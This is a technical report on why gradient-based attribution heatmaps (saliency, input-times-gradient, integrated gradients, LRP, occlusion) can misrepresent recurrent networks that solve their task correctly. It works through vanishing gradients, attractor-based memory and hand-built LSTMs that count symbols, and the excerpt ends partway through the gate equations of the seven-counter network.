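# Why gradient-based attribution heatmaps can fail on recurrent networks that solve their task correctly

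## How recurrent networks and attribution heatmaps work, and what counts as a failure

An attribution heatmap scores how much each input of a neural network mattered to one particular output. In a sentence, the inputs are words or pieces of words (tokens); in a time series, they are measurements at successive moments. A recurrent network reads such a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Analysts use heatmaps of recurrent networks to find the words behind a sentiment label or a translation, and the readings behind a prediction from a patient's clinical record. They also use them on brain-imaging series and on sensor data from machines monitored for faults. Many of these heatmaps use gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, because ordinary deep-learning software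 computes them in a single backward pass. Gradient-based heatmaps of a recurrent network can be badly wrong even when the network gets every answer right.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, gives an example small enough to check by eye. The task is to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but with any number of letters in between. For the string aacb the answer is True, because an a comes before the b, and no other listed pair occurs. Hao set the weights of two LSTMs by hand, so we know how each one solves the task, and both output True for this string. We would expect a heatmap to highlight the two a's and the b and leave the c blank. For one of the networks, three common methods assign the whole score to the final b and none to either a. Other heatmaps of the same string highlight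 the c, which doesn't affect the answer.

### The LSTM

An LSTM keeps two vectors from step to step. The cell state $c_t$ is its store, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the part of the store that the rest of the network can read. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write the usual form, for an input vector $x_t$ at step $t$, as

$$
\begin{aligned}
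i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

These four vectors determine the new cell state and then the new hidden state:

$$
c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t .
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights. The vector $g_t$ holds new content that could be stored, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.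 After the last step $T$, a linear layer turns $h_T$ into one score per class. Below, $F(x)$ is the score of the class being explained.

An input can therefore affect the output either by putting a value into the cell state or by setting a gate that controls what happens to another value. For example, an early *a* that allows a later *b* to count affects the output through a gate.

Gates work best near 0 or 1. A forget gate very close to 1, for example, preserves a stored value almost perfectly over many steps. But the slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which never exceeds 0.25 and approaches 0 as the gate nears either limit. At $z=10$, the gate's value is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005. A gate in this state is called saturated. The derivative still passes along the cell state, where each step multiplies it by $f_t$, but almost none of it passes back through the gate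 to the inputs that determine the gate's value.

### Five ways to score an input

Let $x_{t,i}$ be feature $i$ of the input at step $t$. Saliency is the derivative

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}(x),
$$

on the reasoning that if a tiny change to a feature would move the score a lot, the feature matters. Hao keeps the sign of the derivative, while Arras and colleagues square it.

Input-times-gradient multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

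$$
x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}(x).
$$

In a linear model, each feature adds exactly its coefficient times its value to the output. Gradient-times-input attribution uses the derivative in place of the coefficient, so a feature with the value 0 always scores 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how saliency and input-times-gradient can both fail on a function of one variable. The function is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so both scores are 0, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

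Their remedy is integrated gradients (IG). It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and it averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$
\mathrm{IG}_{t,i}(x) = (x_{t,i}-x'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha .
$$

The idea is that a function which is flat at the input must have changed somewhere along the way. In the example the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. That is the whole change in the output, and it is no accident. IG satisfies completeness:

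$$
\sum_{t,i}\mathrm{IG}_{t,i}(x) = F(x)-F(x').
$$

Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the network's output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to their magnitude and sign. But it fixes only the total, which can be divided among the inputs in any number of ways.

The choice of baseline is slightly awkward. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, though they grant that no real word has that vector. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Zero is also the usual baseline for time series, according to Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) in *TIMING*, whose test cases include predicting patient deaths using MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. They object that the path from zero shrinks every measurement at once, so the points along it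 may be unlike any of the network's training data, and the gradients there may mean little.

Occlusion does without derivatives. It replaces an input with zero and records the drop in the score:

$$
F(x)-F(x_{|x_t=0}).
$$

If an input matters, removing it should change the output. Occlusion tests this by replacing one token at a time with the zero vector, which takes one extra run of the network per token. The choice of the zero vector can be questioned for the same reason as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients (IG).

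Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity to share out. It starts with $F(x)$ at the output and works backwards. Where unit $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}+b_j$ from the units below it, unit $i$ receives

$$
R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j ,
$$

so that each unit gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero; it and the biases absorb a little of the total. An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, and for this step the method needs a separate rule. The one that Arras and colleagues found best passes everything to the signal and nothing to the gate. It follows that an input which acts only by opening a gate gets no credit for doing so, and this is why LRP leaves the a's blank in one of Hao's networks.

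Occlusion and LRP are useful here partly for comparison with the gradient methods. If occlusion fails on the same input as those methods, vanishing derivatives cannot be the whole explanation.

### From feature scores to token scores

Every formula except the one for occlusion gives a score per feature, and a typical language model represents each word as a vector of dozens or hundreds of features. A heatmap needs one number per word, so these scores have to be combined. Hao adds them up with their signs. Others add up the absolute values (the L1 norm), take the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), or take the mean. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists published work that applies three of these methods to the same gradient vector.

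The choice between a signed sum and a norm can determine whether a heatmap is blank. Suppose the derivatives for a token are 0.5 and −0.5. Their signed sum is 0, their L1 norm is 1 and their L2 norm is about 0.71. In Hao's simplest network, nonzero derivatives cancel in the same way, so the signed sum gives every token of every string a saliency of zero.

The input encoding also affects the scores. Hao codes each letter as a vector with a single 1, so that a is (1, 0, 0, 0). Input-times-gradient multiplies the derivatives for the three absent letters by 0, so the sum is the derivative for the letter present. The signed sum of saliency includes the absent letters. If the letter is a, the score therefore also includes the effect of adding a small amount of b, c or d at that position, which few readers of a heatmap would guess.

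On real text, the choice between a mean and an L2 norm over features can make a large difference. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored explanation methods between 0 and 1 on an average of five properties. For their LSTMs, input-times-gradient with the mean scored 0.432 on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, 0.481 on film reviews and 0.441 on tweets. With the L2 norm, the same networks and gradients gave 0.820, 0.685 and 0.693. (The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of features, so both rank the tokens of a sentence in the same order.) Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many values smooths the differences away. The effect depends on the method, since for plain saliency the two versions scored almost the same on e-SNLI, 0.795 and 0.800. The average also includes agreement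 with human annotators, so it is a poor measure of how accurately a method describes the network.

The norm is not always the right choice. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it. Taking the norm also loses completeness, which the signed sum of IG scores preserves.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would know when to trust the model, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

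Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human labels of the important words, because those labels describe how a person would do the task. Consistent with this, Atanasova and colleagues found that high faithfulness scores and high agreement with human annotators did not reliably occur in the same models.

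For most networks, researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Hand-built networks are an exception to Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, because the person who chose the weights knows how the computation runs and can compare a heatmap with it.

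### Four causes of a wrong-looking heatmap

A heatmap of a recurrent network may look wrong even when the attribution method is not at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the model from errors in the method, or either from side effects of altering the data. For recurrent networks, it helps to distinguish four possible explanations.

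A heatmap may look odd because the network has not learned the task. Arras and colleagues show a sentiment classifier that misjudged the sentence "it never fails to engage us". They read the heatmap as showing that the classifier ignored "never", perhaps because "fails" carried such strong negative sentiment. Such a heatmap may be faithful to the classifier, which is what needs repair.

The method may give wrong scores for a network that works. The flat function above is the clearest example. Its derivative is correctly computed as zero, but zero is the wrong score for the only input that matters.

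The computation may be inaccurate. Software replaces the integral in IG with a sum over a finite number of steps, and a nearly saturated gate is hard to integrate because all of its change happens in a narrow stretch of the path. For example, the steep sigmoid $F(x)=\sigma(100(x-0.5))$, with baseline 0 and input 1, has a true IG score of 1. The usual sum gives 2.5 with 10 steps, because one step lands exactly on the steep part, and 0.19 with 11 steps, because every step misses the middle. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear. Completeness provides a check because the scores should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. If they do not, more steps are needed, but even a correct total could hide errors of opposite sign on different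 inputs. LRP can also have numerical problems, and Hao traces some blank LRP heatmaps to stored values that come out as zero.

Finally, the expected heatmap may be wrong. For one of Hao's networks, occlusion gives both a's in aacb a score of zero, because removing either a leaves the other before the b and the output does not change. Zero is correct if the heatmap should show which single letters the output depends on, but wrong if it should show which letters took part in the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a related numerical example. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, IG credits the whole output to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the orders in which inputs arrive credits half to each input. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

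Expectations about what a heatmap should highlight can also be factually wrong. Experimenters often plant a signal in artificial data and count a heatmap as correct if it highlights that signal. Jang and colleagues point out that the model may not use the planted points. It may have learned to predict the label another way.

A perfect test score shows only that the network learned the task, and only for inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show which mechanism produces the outputs. Hao's two networks for the pair task return the same answer on every string by different mechanisms, and their heatmaps differ radically. A correct output also doesn't guarantee a useful gradient, since a function can have the right value at a point where its derivative is zero. Nor does accuracy indicate whether ten steps are enough to approximate an integral.

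Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens into real texts and let those tokens determine the label. Their LSTMs reached at least 99.8 per cent accuracy on such test texts, while control models trained without the special tokens scored 50 per cent, the chance level. Nothing else in the texts revealed the label, so the first group of models must have used the special tokens. This is good evidence about which tokens matter, but weaker evidence about how much each should score. In one version, the order of two tokens determines the label. Bastings and colleagues count both as important, though they note that the first token already reveals the label. A network that checks for both tokens and one that relies mostly on the first could pass this test equally well, but a faithful method should give them different heatmaps.

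## Mathematical evidence: a network can remember an input while its gradient goes to zero

A network can store an early input so that very slight changes to it make no difference. A gradient-based score for that input is then close to zero, even though the output depends entirely on it. This follows from the chain rule and some facts about stable states that researchers worked out in the 1990s to explain why recurrent networks are hard to train.

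### One factor for every step

Let $s_t$ stand for everything the network carries from step $t$ to the next. In an LSTM, that is the cell state and the hidden state together. An early input $x_t$ can reach the output only through $s_t$, then $s_{t+1}$, and so on up to the last state $s_T$, so the chain rule gives

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_T}\left(\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\right)\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}.
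$$

The bracket has one factor for every step between the input and the end of the sequence. Each factor measures how much a small change in one state changes the next. Over twenty steps, factors of 0.5 shrink the change to about a millionth of its original size, and factors of 2 enlarge it about a million times. In a network with many units, the factors are matrices, but multiplying them repeatedly can shrink or enlarge the result in the same way.

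The gradient for the last input isn't multiplied by any such product. If the factors are mostly below 1, a saliency heatmap will therefore tend to highlight inputs near the end of the sequence, regardless of which inputs the network's answer depends on. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio traced the difficulty of learning long-range connections to this long product. They proposed adding units that change slowly, so that some paths between distant steps have fewer factors.

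### What the forget gate preserves

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the argument to LSTMs. They differentiated each hidden state with respect to the one before it. For a single unit, and with one misprinted factor corrected, their expansion is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} ={}& \tanh(c_t)\,o_t(1-o_t)W_o \\
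&+ o_t\bigl(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\bigr)\bigl[\,c_{t-1}f_t(1-f_t)W_f + g_t\,i_t(1-i_t)W_i \\
&\qquad\qquad + i_t(1-g_t^2)W_g + f_t\,\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

Four of the five terms contain a recurrent weight. Ismail and colleagues argue that these die away over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. That leaves the output gate times the slope of tanh times the forget gate:

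$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\approx o_t\bigl(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\bigr)f_t .
$$

They conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency an early input keeps, and that this saliency eventually disappears. They then test the claim on time series with planted signals.

The four omitted terms describe how the previous hidden state affects the gates and the new content. An early *a* that allows a later *b* to count may act entirely through these terms. Dropping them is reasonable when the recurrent weights are small, but a network that solves its task need not have small recurrent weights.

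The remaining factor also overstates the decay. The final $f_t$ in the expansion is the derivative of the new cell state with respect to the old cell state, and the old cell state doesn't pass through the output gate or the tanh on its way. Those two apply only once, when the network reads the cell at the end. If we hold the gates fixed, the derivative along the cell is

$$
\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t}=o_T\bigl(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\bigr)\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k .
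$$

If the forget gate is 1, the output gate is 0.9 and the slope of tanh is 0.8 at every step, the approximation of Ismail and colleagues multiplies by 0.72 fifty times and gives about 0.00000007, while the derivative along the cell is 0.72. Their conclusion about the forget gate still holds after the correction, because the forget gates are the only factors left in the product.

How fast that product shrinks depends heavily on the gate's value. Over 50 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.005 of the gradient, a gate of 0.99 leaves about 0.6, and a gate of 1 leaves all of it. Decay is therefore common but not inevitable, and an LSTM whose forget gates stay very close to 1 can have a substantial gradient at its first input.

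When the gradient fades along the cell, the stored content fades at the same rate. Step $t$ writes $i_t g_t$ into the cell, and $i_t g_t \prod f_k$ remains at the end of the sequence, where $\prod f_k$ is the same product that appears in the gradient. With a forget gate of 0.9, the cell retains about 0.5% of what it stored 50 steps earlier. A heatmap that fades at this rate is partly accurate, because the network has lost most of the value, but the network may still rely on what remains. A large output weight can let that small remainder determine the output, and the early input may also have changed a gate or another unit before its stored value faded.

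### A memory that small changes do not disturb

A stronger argument concerns networks that lose nothing. Consider a network with one unit,

$$
h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad h_0=0,
$$

in which only the first input is nonzero. The task is to report the sign of that input at the end of the sequence, and the output is the last state. The figures given for this network are the author's own calculations, and anyone can repeat them with a few lines of code. The design itself is older: Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used a neuron of this form, with an adjustable weight in place of the 2.

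If the first input is 1, the state goes from 0.762 to 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956, and settles near 0.957, where $h=\tanh(2h)$. Any positive first input leads to the same value, and any negative one leads to −0.957. The network therefore classifies every sequence correctly, however long it is.

The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is $2(1-h_t^2)$, which is about 0.166 once the state has settled. Ten steps at that rate multiply the gradient by about $1.6\times10^{-8}$. If the first input is 1 and ten steps follow, the gradient is about $1.8\times10^{-8}$, counting the early states that have not yet settled. After sixty steps instead of ten, it is so small that single-precision software would round it to zero.

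The resulting heatmaps are wrong. The saliency of the eleventh and last input is 0.083, more than four million times that of the first, even though every input after the first is zero. Rescaling the colours would not help, because the heatmap would still highlight the end of the sequence. Input-times-gradient gives the zero inputs a score of exactly 0 and the first input a score of $1.8\times10^{-8}$, so its heatmap is blank. Occlusion correctly attributes the whole output to the first input, because replacing that input with zero reduces the output from 0.957 to 0.

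The gradient vanishes for the same reason that the memory is reliable. The unit shrinks small disturbances to its state at every step, so once the first input has been 1, later inputs smaller than 0.53 in magnitude cannot make the state negative, even if they are all negative. By the second step, a slight change to the first input is also a small disturbance to the state, so its effect shrinks in the same way.

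We can make the trade-off exact. Suppose that each step shrinks any difference between two nearby states to at most $\lambda$ times its size, with $\lambda<1$, and that noise shifts the state by at most $b$ at each step. The shifts then add up to no more than

$$
b+\lambda b+\lambda^2 b+\cdots=\frac{b}{1-\lambda}.
$$

The state stays within a distance $d$ of where it should be if the noise per step, $b$, is at most $(1-\lambda)d$. But $n$ steps multiply the gradient by at most $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda=0.99$, up to about 60 per cent of the gradient can survive 50 steps, but the memory is guaranteed only against noise of up to $0.01d$ per step. With $\lambda=0.166$, the guarantee covers noise of up to $0.83d$ per step, but less than 1 per cent of the gradient survives three steps.

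Bengio and his co-authors proved the general version. They consider a state that evolves as $s_t=M(s_{t-1})+u_t$, where $M$ is the network's own map and $u_t$ is the input. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which nearby states move, and its basin of attraction is the region from which the network ends up there. To store a bit, the network keeps its state in one basin rather than another. The proof concerns hyperbolic attractors, at which all eigenvalues of the derivative of $M$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Around such an attractor is a part of the basin in which repeated application of $M$ continues to shrink small differences, and Bengio and colleagues call a network robustly latched while its state stays in this part. Their theorem is that if the network remains robustly latched after time 0, then

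$$
\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_0}\to 0\quad\text{as}\quad t\to\infty .
$$

In the one-unit network, the shrinking region consists of all states above 0.707 or below −0.707. A first input of 1 immediately puts the state in this region.

A network could instead keep its state where $M$ enlarges differences. The gradient would then survive, but so would the noise, which could push the state into the wrong basin. Bengio and Frasconi's *Credit Assignment through Time* presents the result as a choice between reliable storage with vanishing gradients and gradients that flow backwards through a system that can't store bits reliably when its inputs are noisy.

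The result also holds for memories larger than a single bit. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes that a network with any number of stable states has a reliable discrete memory and a vanishing gradient. Hopfield networks, which store each remembered item as a stable state, are an example. Bengio and colleagues extend their proof to states that repeat in a cycle, and *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) gives a more general theorem relating fixed points and cycles to gradients.

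### Forgetting and remembering can look alike

If we replace the 2 in the one-unit network with 0.5, the network forgets. A first input of 1 sets its state to 0.762, which falls to 0.0007 after ten more steps. An input of −0.001 at the last step would reverse the state's sign. The gradient at the first input is about 0.00034, some 19,000 times the gradient of the network that remembers.

With the weight 0.5, the map shrinks differences everywhere, so all starting points converge and the network loses the information. With the weight 2, it shrinks differences near 0.957 and −0.957 but doubles them around 0, which keeps positive and negative inputs apart. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) draws the same distinction in terms of information. A network whose map shrinks all differences may be unable to retain information indefinitely, but retaining information and having a usable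 gradient are distinct, though related, properties.

A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't show that a network has forgotten an early input. According to *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), it means that the state is close to an attractor it would also have reached from any nearby starting point. If the network has only one attractor, the early input has been lost. But if it has several, the early input may have determined which one the state reached, even though the derivative at a single point is still nearly zero.

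Not every network has to remember this way. An LSTM can keep noise out of its cell by closing the input gate, so it doesn't have to shrink disturbances after they enter. With a forget gate very close to 1, the stored value barely changes. The eigenvalue for that direction is almost 1, and at exactly 1 the theorem would not apply. If the input to the forget gate's sigmoid is 10, for example, the cell keeps 99.8 per cent of both the value and the gradient over 50 steps.

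But an LSTM can also behave like the one-unit network. Set its forget gate to 0 and its input and output gates to 1, and a single unit becomes

$$
h_t=\tanh\bigl(\tanh(W_g h_{t-1}+U_g x_t)\bigr),
$$

which has two stable states whenever $W_g$ is greater than 1. In this LSTM, the term that Ismail and colleagues kept is zero at every step, and the memory depends entirely on one of the terms that they dropped. The two kinds of LSTM could be equally accurate and have completely different gradients at their early inputs.

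### From training to heatmaps

Bengio and colleagues wrote about learning. Training adjusts the weights by following the derivative of an error, and a contribution from an early step $t$ to that derivative has the form

$$
\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{error}}{\partial s_T}\;\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_t}\;\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial W}.
$$

Saliency uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, rather than the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, but both contain the same vanishing middle factor.

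In their experiment, they used gradient descent to adjust the single neuron's recurrent weight and its first three inputs directly, instead of training a network to compute those inputs. The remaining inputs, up to step 20, were random noise. The neuron was supposed to end at 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. Adjusting an early input requires the derivative of the error with respect to that input, which is the saliency used in a heatmap multiplied by a factor that depends on the error. Over 18 runs for each combination of starting weight and noise level, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight small. With much longer sequences, training became extremely difficult.

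Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that training a network to have a robust memory may still work on a particular task, and they suggest setting some weights from prior knowledge or starting with short sequences. In training, a vanishing gradient matters mainly because it makes good weights hard to find. But someone who makes a heatmap usually has a network that already works, and if it works by latching, the small gradient at the early inputs is a permanent property of the solution.

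One remedy they tried was to replace the smooth unit with one that can only output 1 or −1. Instead of a derivative, they passed back the change they wanted in the unit's output, which was 2, −2 or none, and used a simple rule to determine what change in its inputs would produce it. This signal does not fade as it goes round the loop, even though the unit stores its bit robustly. So we can trace an output back to an early input through a robust memory if we consider changes large enough to flip the stored bit, rather than the infinitely small changes that a derivative measures.

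### Integrated gradients and the missing step

IG also accounts for larger changes, because it follows the input from the baseline to its actual value. In the one-unit network with a baseline of zeros, only the first input differs from its baseline value, so by completeness its exact IG score must equal the whole change in the output, $0.957-0=0.957$. Sundararajan and colleagues require any attribution method to meet a weaker condition: if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input must get a nonzero score. Exact IG always meets this condition. Saliency and input-times-gradient also meet it here, but their scores differ from zero by only $1.8\times10^{-8}$.

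The credit comes from a tiny part of the path. At the baseline, the state stays at 0 and each step doubles any small change, so with ten steps after the first the gradient is $2^{10}=1024$. The gradient then falls steeply. When the first input reaches 0.005, the output is already 0.951, so more than 99 per cent of the change happens in the first 0.5 per cent of the path.

Grosse and Ba explain the general pattern in their lecture *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients*. Gradients vanish inside a basin of attraction because a small change in the starting point still leads to the same attractor. They explode on the boundary between two basins, where a small change can lead to a different attractor. Zero is on the boundary between the positive and negative basins.

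This is a problem for the usual advice about baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's score is near zero, so that the attributions describe the input alone. The zero baseline in the example fully meets this condition. But in a network that settles each sequence firmly into one of two classes, an input that favours neither class is likely to be close to a boundary, where the gradient changes fastest.

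Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 50 equal steps are far too coarse here. The usual sum takes its first gradient at the end of the first step, where the input is 0.02 and the gradient has dropped to 0.024, so it returns about 0.0005. If the sum includes the baseline point and leaves out the final input instead, the gradient of 1024 at the baseline contributes $1024/50$, and the result is about 20.5. Averaging the two sums gives about 10.2.

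| Equal steps | Baseline point left out | Baseline point included | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005 | 20.5 | 0.957 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.48 | 0.957 |
| 11,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.957 |

Even 1,000 integration steps give less than half of the correct score, and getting within 5 per cent takes about 11,000. Each additional step in the sequence doubles the gradient at the baseline, which doubles the number of integration steps needed. With twenty steps after the first input instead of ten, the sum would need about eleven million integration steps. Concentrating the points near the baseline would reduce the number needed, but we would have to know that the sensitivity is there.

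The exact IG scores are fine, but a user who sees a blank IG heatmap might conclude that the method can't handle this kind of memory. The completeness check prevents that mistake, because a total of 0.0005 or 20.5 instead of 0.957 shows that the integration has failed. Input-times-gradient also misses the total, but more computation won't fix this because its derivative is already correct.

The check detects inaccurate integration but can't detect a bad explanation. A heatmap that gave the whole 0.957 to the last input would pass. Even when IG scores are exact, passing the check doesn't establish what they mean. Suppose the second input in the example is −1.4 instead of 0. The state drops to 0.12, recovers, and ends at 0.957 as before, so the output still gives the correct sign of the first input. Near the baseline, where almost all the sensitivity lies, the output depends on $2x_1+x_2$.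 IG therefore divides the total in the ratio 2 to −1.4, giving the first input about 3.19 and the second about −2.23.

These scores add up correctly, but the output can never go above 1 or below −1. Removing the second input would change the output by about 0.00001, so occlusion gives that input a score of almost zero. The negative IG score makes some sense if the heatmap is meant to show that the second input pushed against the answer, but it is misleading if the heatmap is meant to show how much the answer depended on that input. The completeness check gives the same result under either interpretation.

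## Hand-built networks that count symbols

We could judge the heatmaps of the one-unit network because we knew how it stored its input. Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand for the same reason. When a heatmap of a trained network highlights an unexpected word, either the network relies on that word or the attribution method is wrong, and we can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Hao notes that earlier studies had found some methods sensitive to features that don't affect a model's behaviour, and others insensitive to that behaviour.

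Two of the four networks work by counting. As Hao mentions, Weiss and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained to recognise strings such as aaabbb, with equal numbers of a's and b's, also learn to use parts of the cell state as counters. The mechanism is therefore realistic, even though these particular weights were not learned by training.

Hao shows most heatmaps as colours rather than numbers, so the individual scores below are this report's own calculations from the published weights, except where the text credits them to Hao.

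### One counter

The counting task is to decide whether a string of a's and b's contains strictly more a's than b's. The answer is True for aaab and False for ab and bbbba. Since every letter changes the count by the same amount, Hao expects a heatmap to give all letters scores of roughly the same size, with opposite signs for a and b.

The network has a single hidden unit. Its three gates are fixed at $\sigma(50)$, which is 1 for practical purposes, so the cell state is a running total:

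$$
c_t=c_{t-1}+\tanh\bigl(u\,(x_{t,a}-x_{t,b})\bigr).
$$

Each a adds $v=\tanh(u)$ to the count, and each b subtracts it. Hao uses $u=0.5$, which makes $v$ about 0.46. If the string has $n$ more a's than b's, the count ends at $nv$ and the score for True is $F=\tanh(nv)$. The score for False is a constant, half of $\tanh(v)$, so the network outputs True whenever $n$ is at least 1. No input can change the False score, so heatmaps for that class are correctly blank.

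The derivatives of the True score are the same at every step of the string:

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,a}}=u\,(1-v^2)\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2(nv)\bigr)=-\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,b}}.
$$

Signed saliency adds these two derivatives, which cancel at every position. For aaabb they are 0.32 and −0.32. The L1 norm would give every letter 0.64, which fairly represents how much each letter matters, though not its direction. The saliency heatmaps are blank because the features are added with their signs, so they don't show that the gradient has vanished.

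Input-times-gradient keeps only the derivative for the letter that is present, so it gives each a in aaabb a score of 0.32 and each b a score of −0.32. For IG with a baseline of zeros, the integral has a simple answer. Halfway along the path, for example, every letter has half its usual value, and the count is $n\tanh(u/2)$. In general, each a receives

$$
\int_0^1 u\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2(\alpha u)\bigr)\bigl(1-\tanh^2(n\tanh(\alpha u))\bigr)\,d\alpha=\frac{\tanh(nv)}{n},
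$$

and each b receives the negative of this. (If the numbers of a's and b's are equal, the score is $v$.) For aaabb that gives ±0.43, and the five scores add up to the output of 0.43, as completeness requires. Hao found that both methods fully matched expectations on this task. Occlusion comes close, but it gives the rarer letter a smaller score. In aaabb, removing an a lowers the score by 0.43 and removing a b raises it by 0.30.

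Input-times-gradient and IG agree only when the surplus is small. Each additional a shrinks the input-times-gradient score to about 0.4 of its previous size, because the final tanh flattens as the count grows. Hao displays a heatmap as all zeros if every score lies within $10^{-5}$ of zero. The score is $2.4\times10^{-5}$ at a surplus of 12 and $9.5\times10^{-6}$ at 13. Input-times-gradient would therefore produce a blank heatmap for a string of thirteen a's, even though the network classifies it correctly, while IG would assign 0.077 to each a.

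In the one-unit network of the previous section, the gradient faded on its way back through the sequence. Here the forget gate is practically 1, so the gradient doesn't fade along the sequence, and the first a scores exactly as much as the last. The gradient is lost in a single operation, when the network reads out the total. The blank heatmap is also easier to defend here, because the count would stay far above zero without any one of the thirteen a's, and occlusion therefore gives each only 0.00002. IG instead divides the whole output among the letters that built it up.

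### Seven counters

The second task, from the opening example, is to find ab, bc, cd or dc in a string, with gaps allowed. Hao calls it the SP task, after the strictly piecewise languages of formal language theory, which researchers use to test whether networks can connect distant symbols. The expected heatmap gives a letter a nonzero score if and only if it is part of one of these pairs in the string. In acb, the a and b should have nonzero scores and the c should have a score of zero.

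The network has seven counters. The first four count the a's, b's, c's and d's. The fifth counts b's that complete a pair with an earlier letter, the sixth counts such c's and the seventh such d's. The content offered to the counters is

$$
g_t=\tanh(u\,M x_t),\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}
1&0&0&0\\
0&1&0&0\\
0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&1\\
0&1&0&0\\
0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&1
\end{pmatrix},
$$

so that a b, for example, offers $v$ to counters two and five. The first four counters always accept. The other three have input gates controlled by the first four. With $h_1$ to $h_4$ standing for the hidden values of the first four counters after the previous step, these gates are

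$$
i_5=\sigma\bigl(50(2h_1-1)\bigr),\quad
i_6=\sigma\bigl(50(2h_2+2h_4-1)\bigr),\quad
i_7=\sigma\bigl(50(2h_3-1)\bigr).
$$

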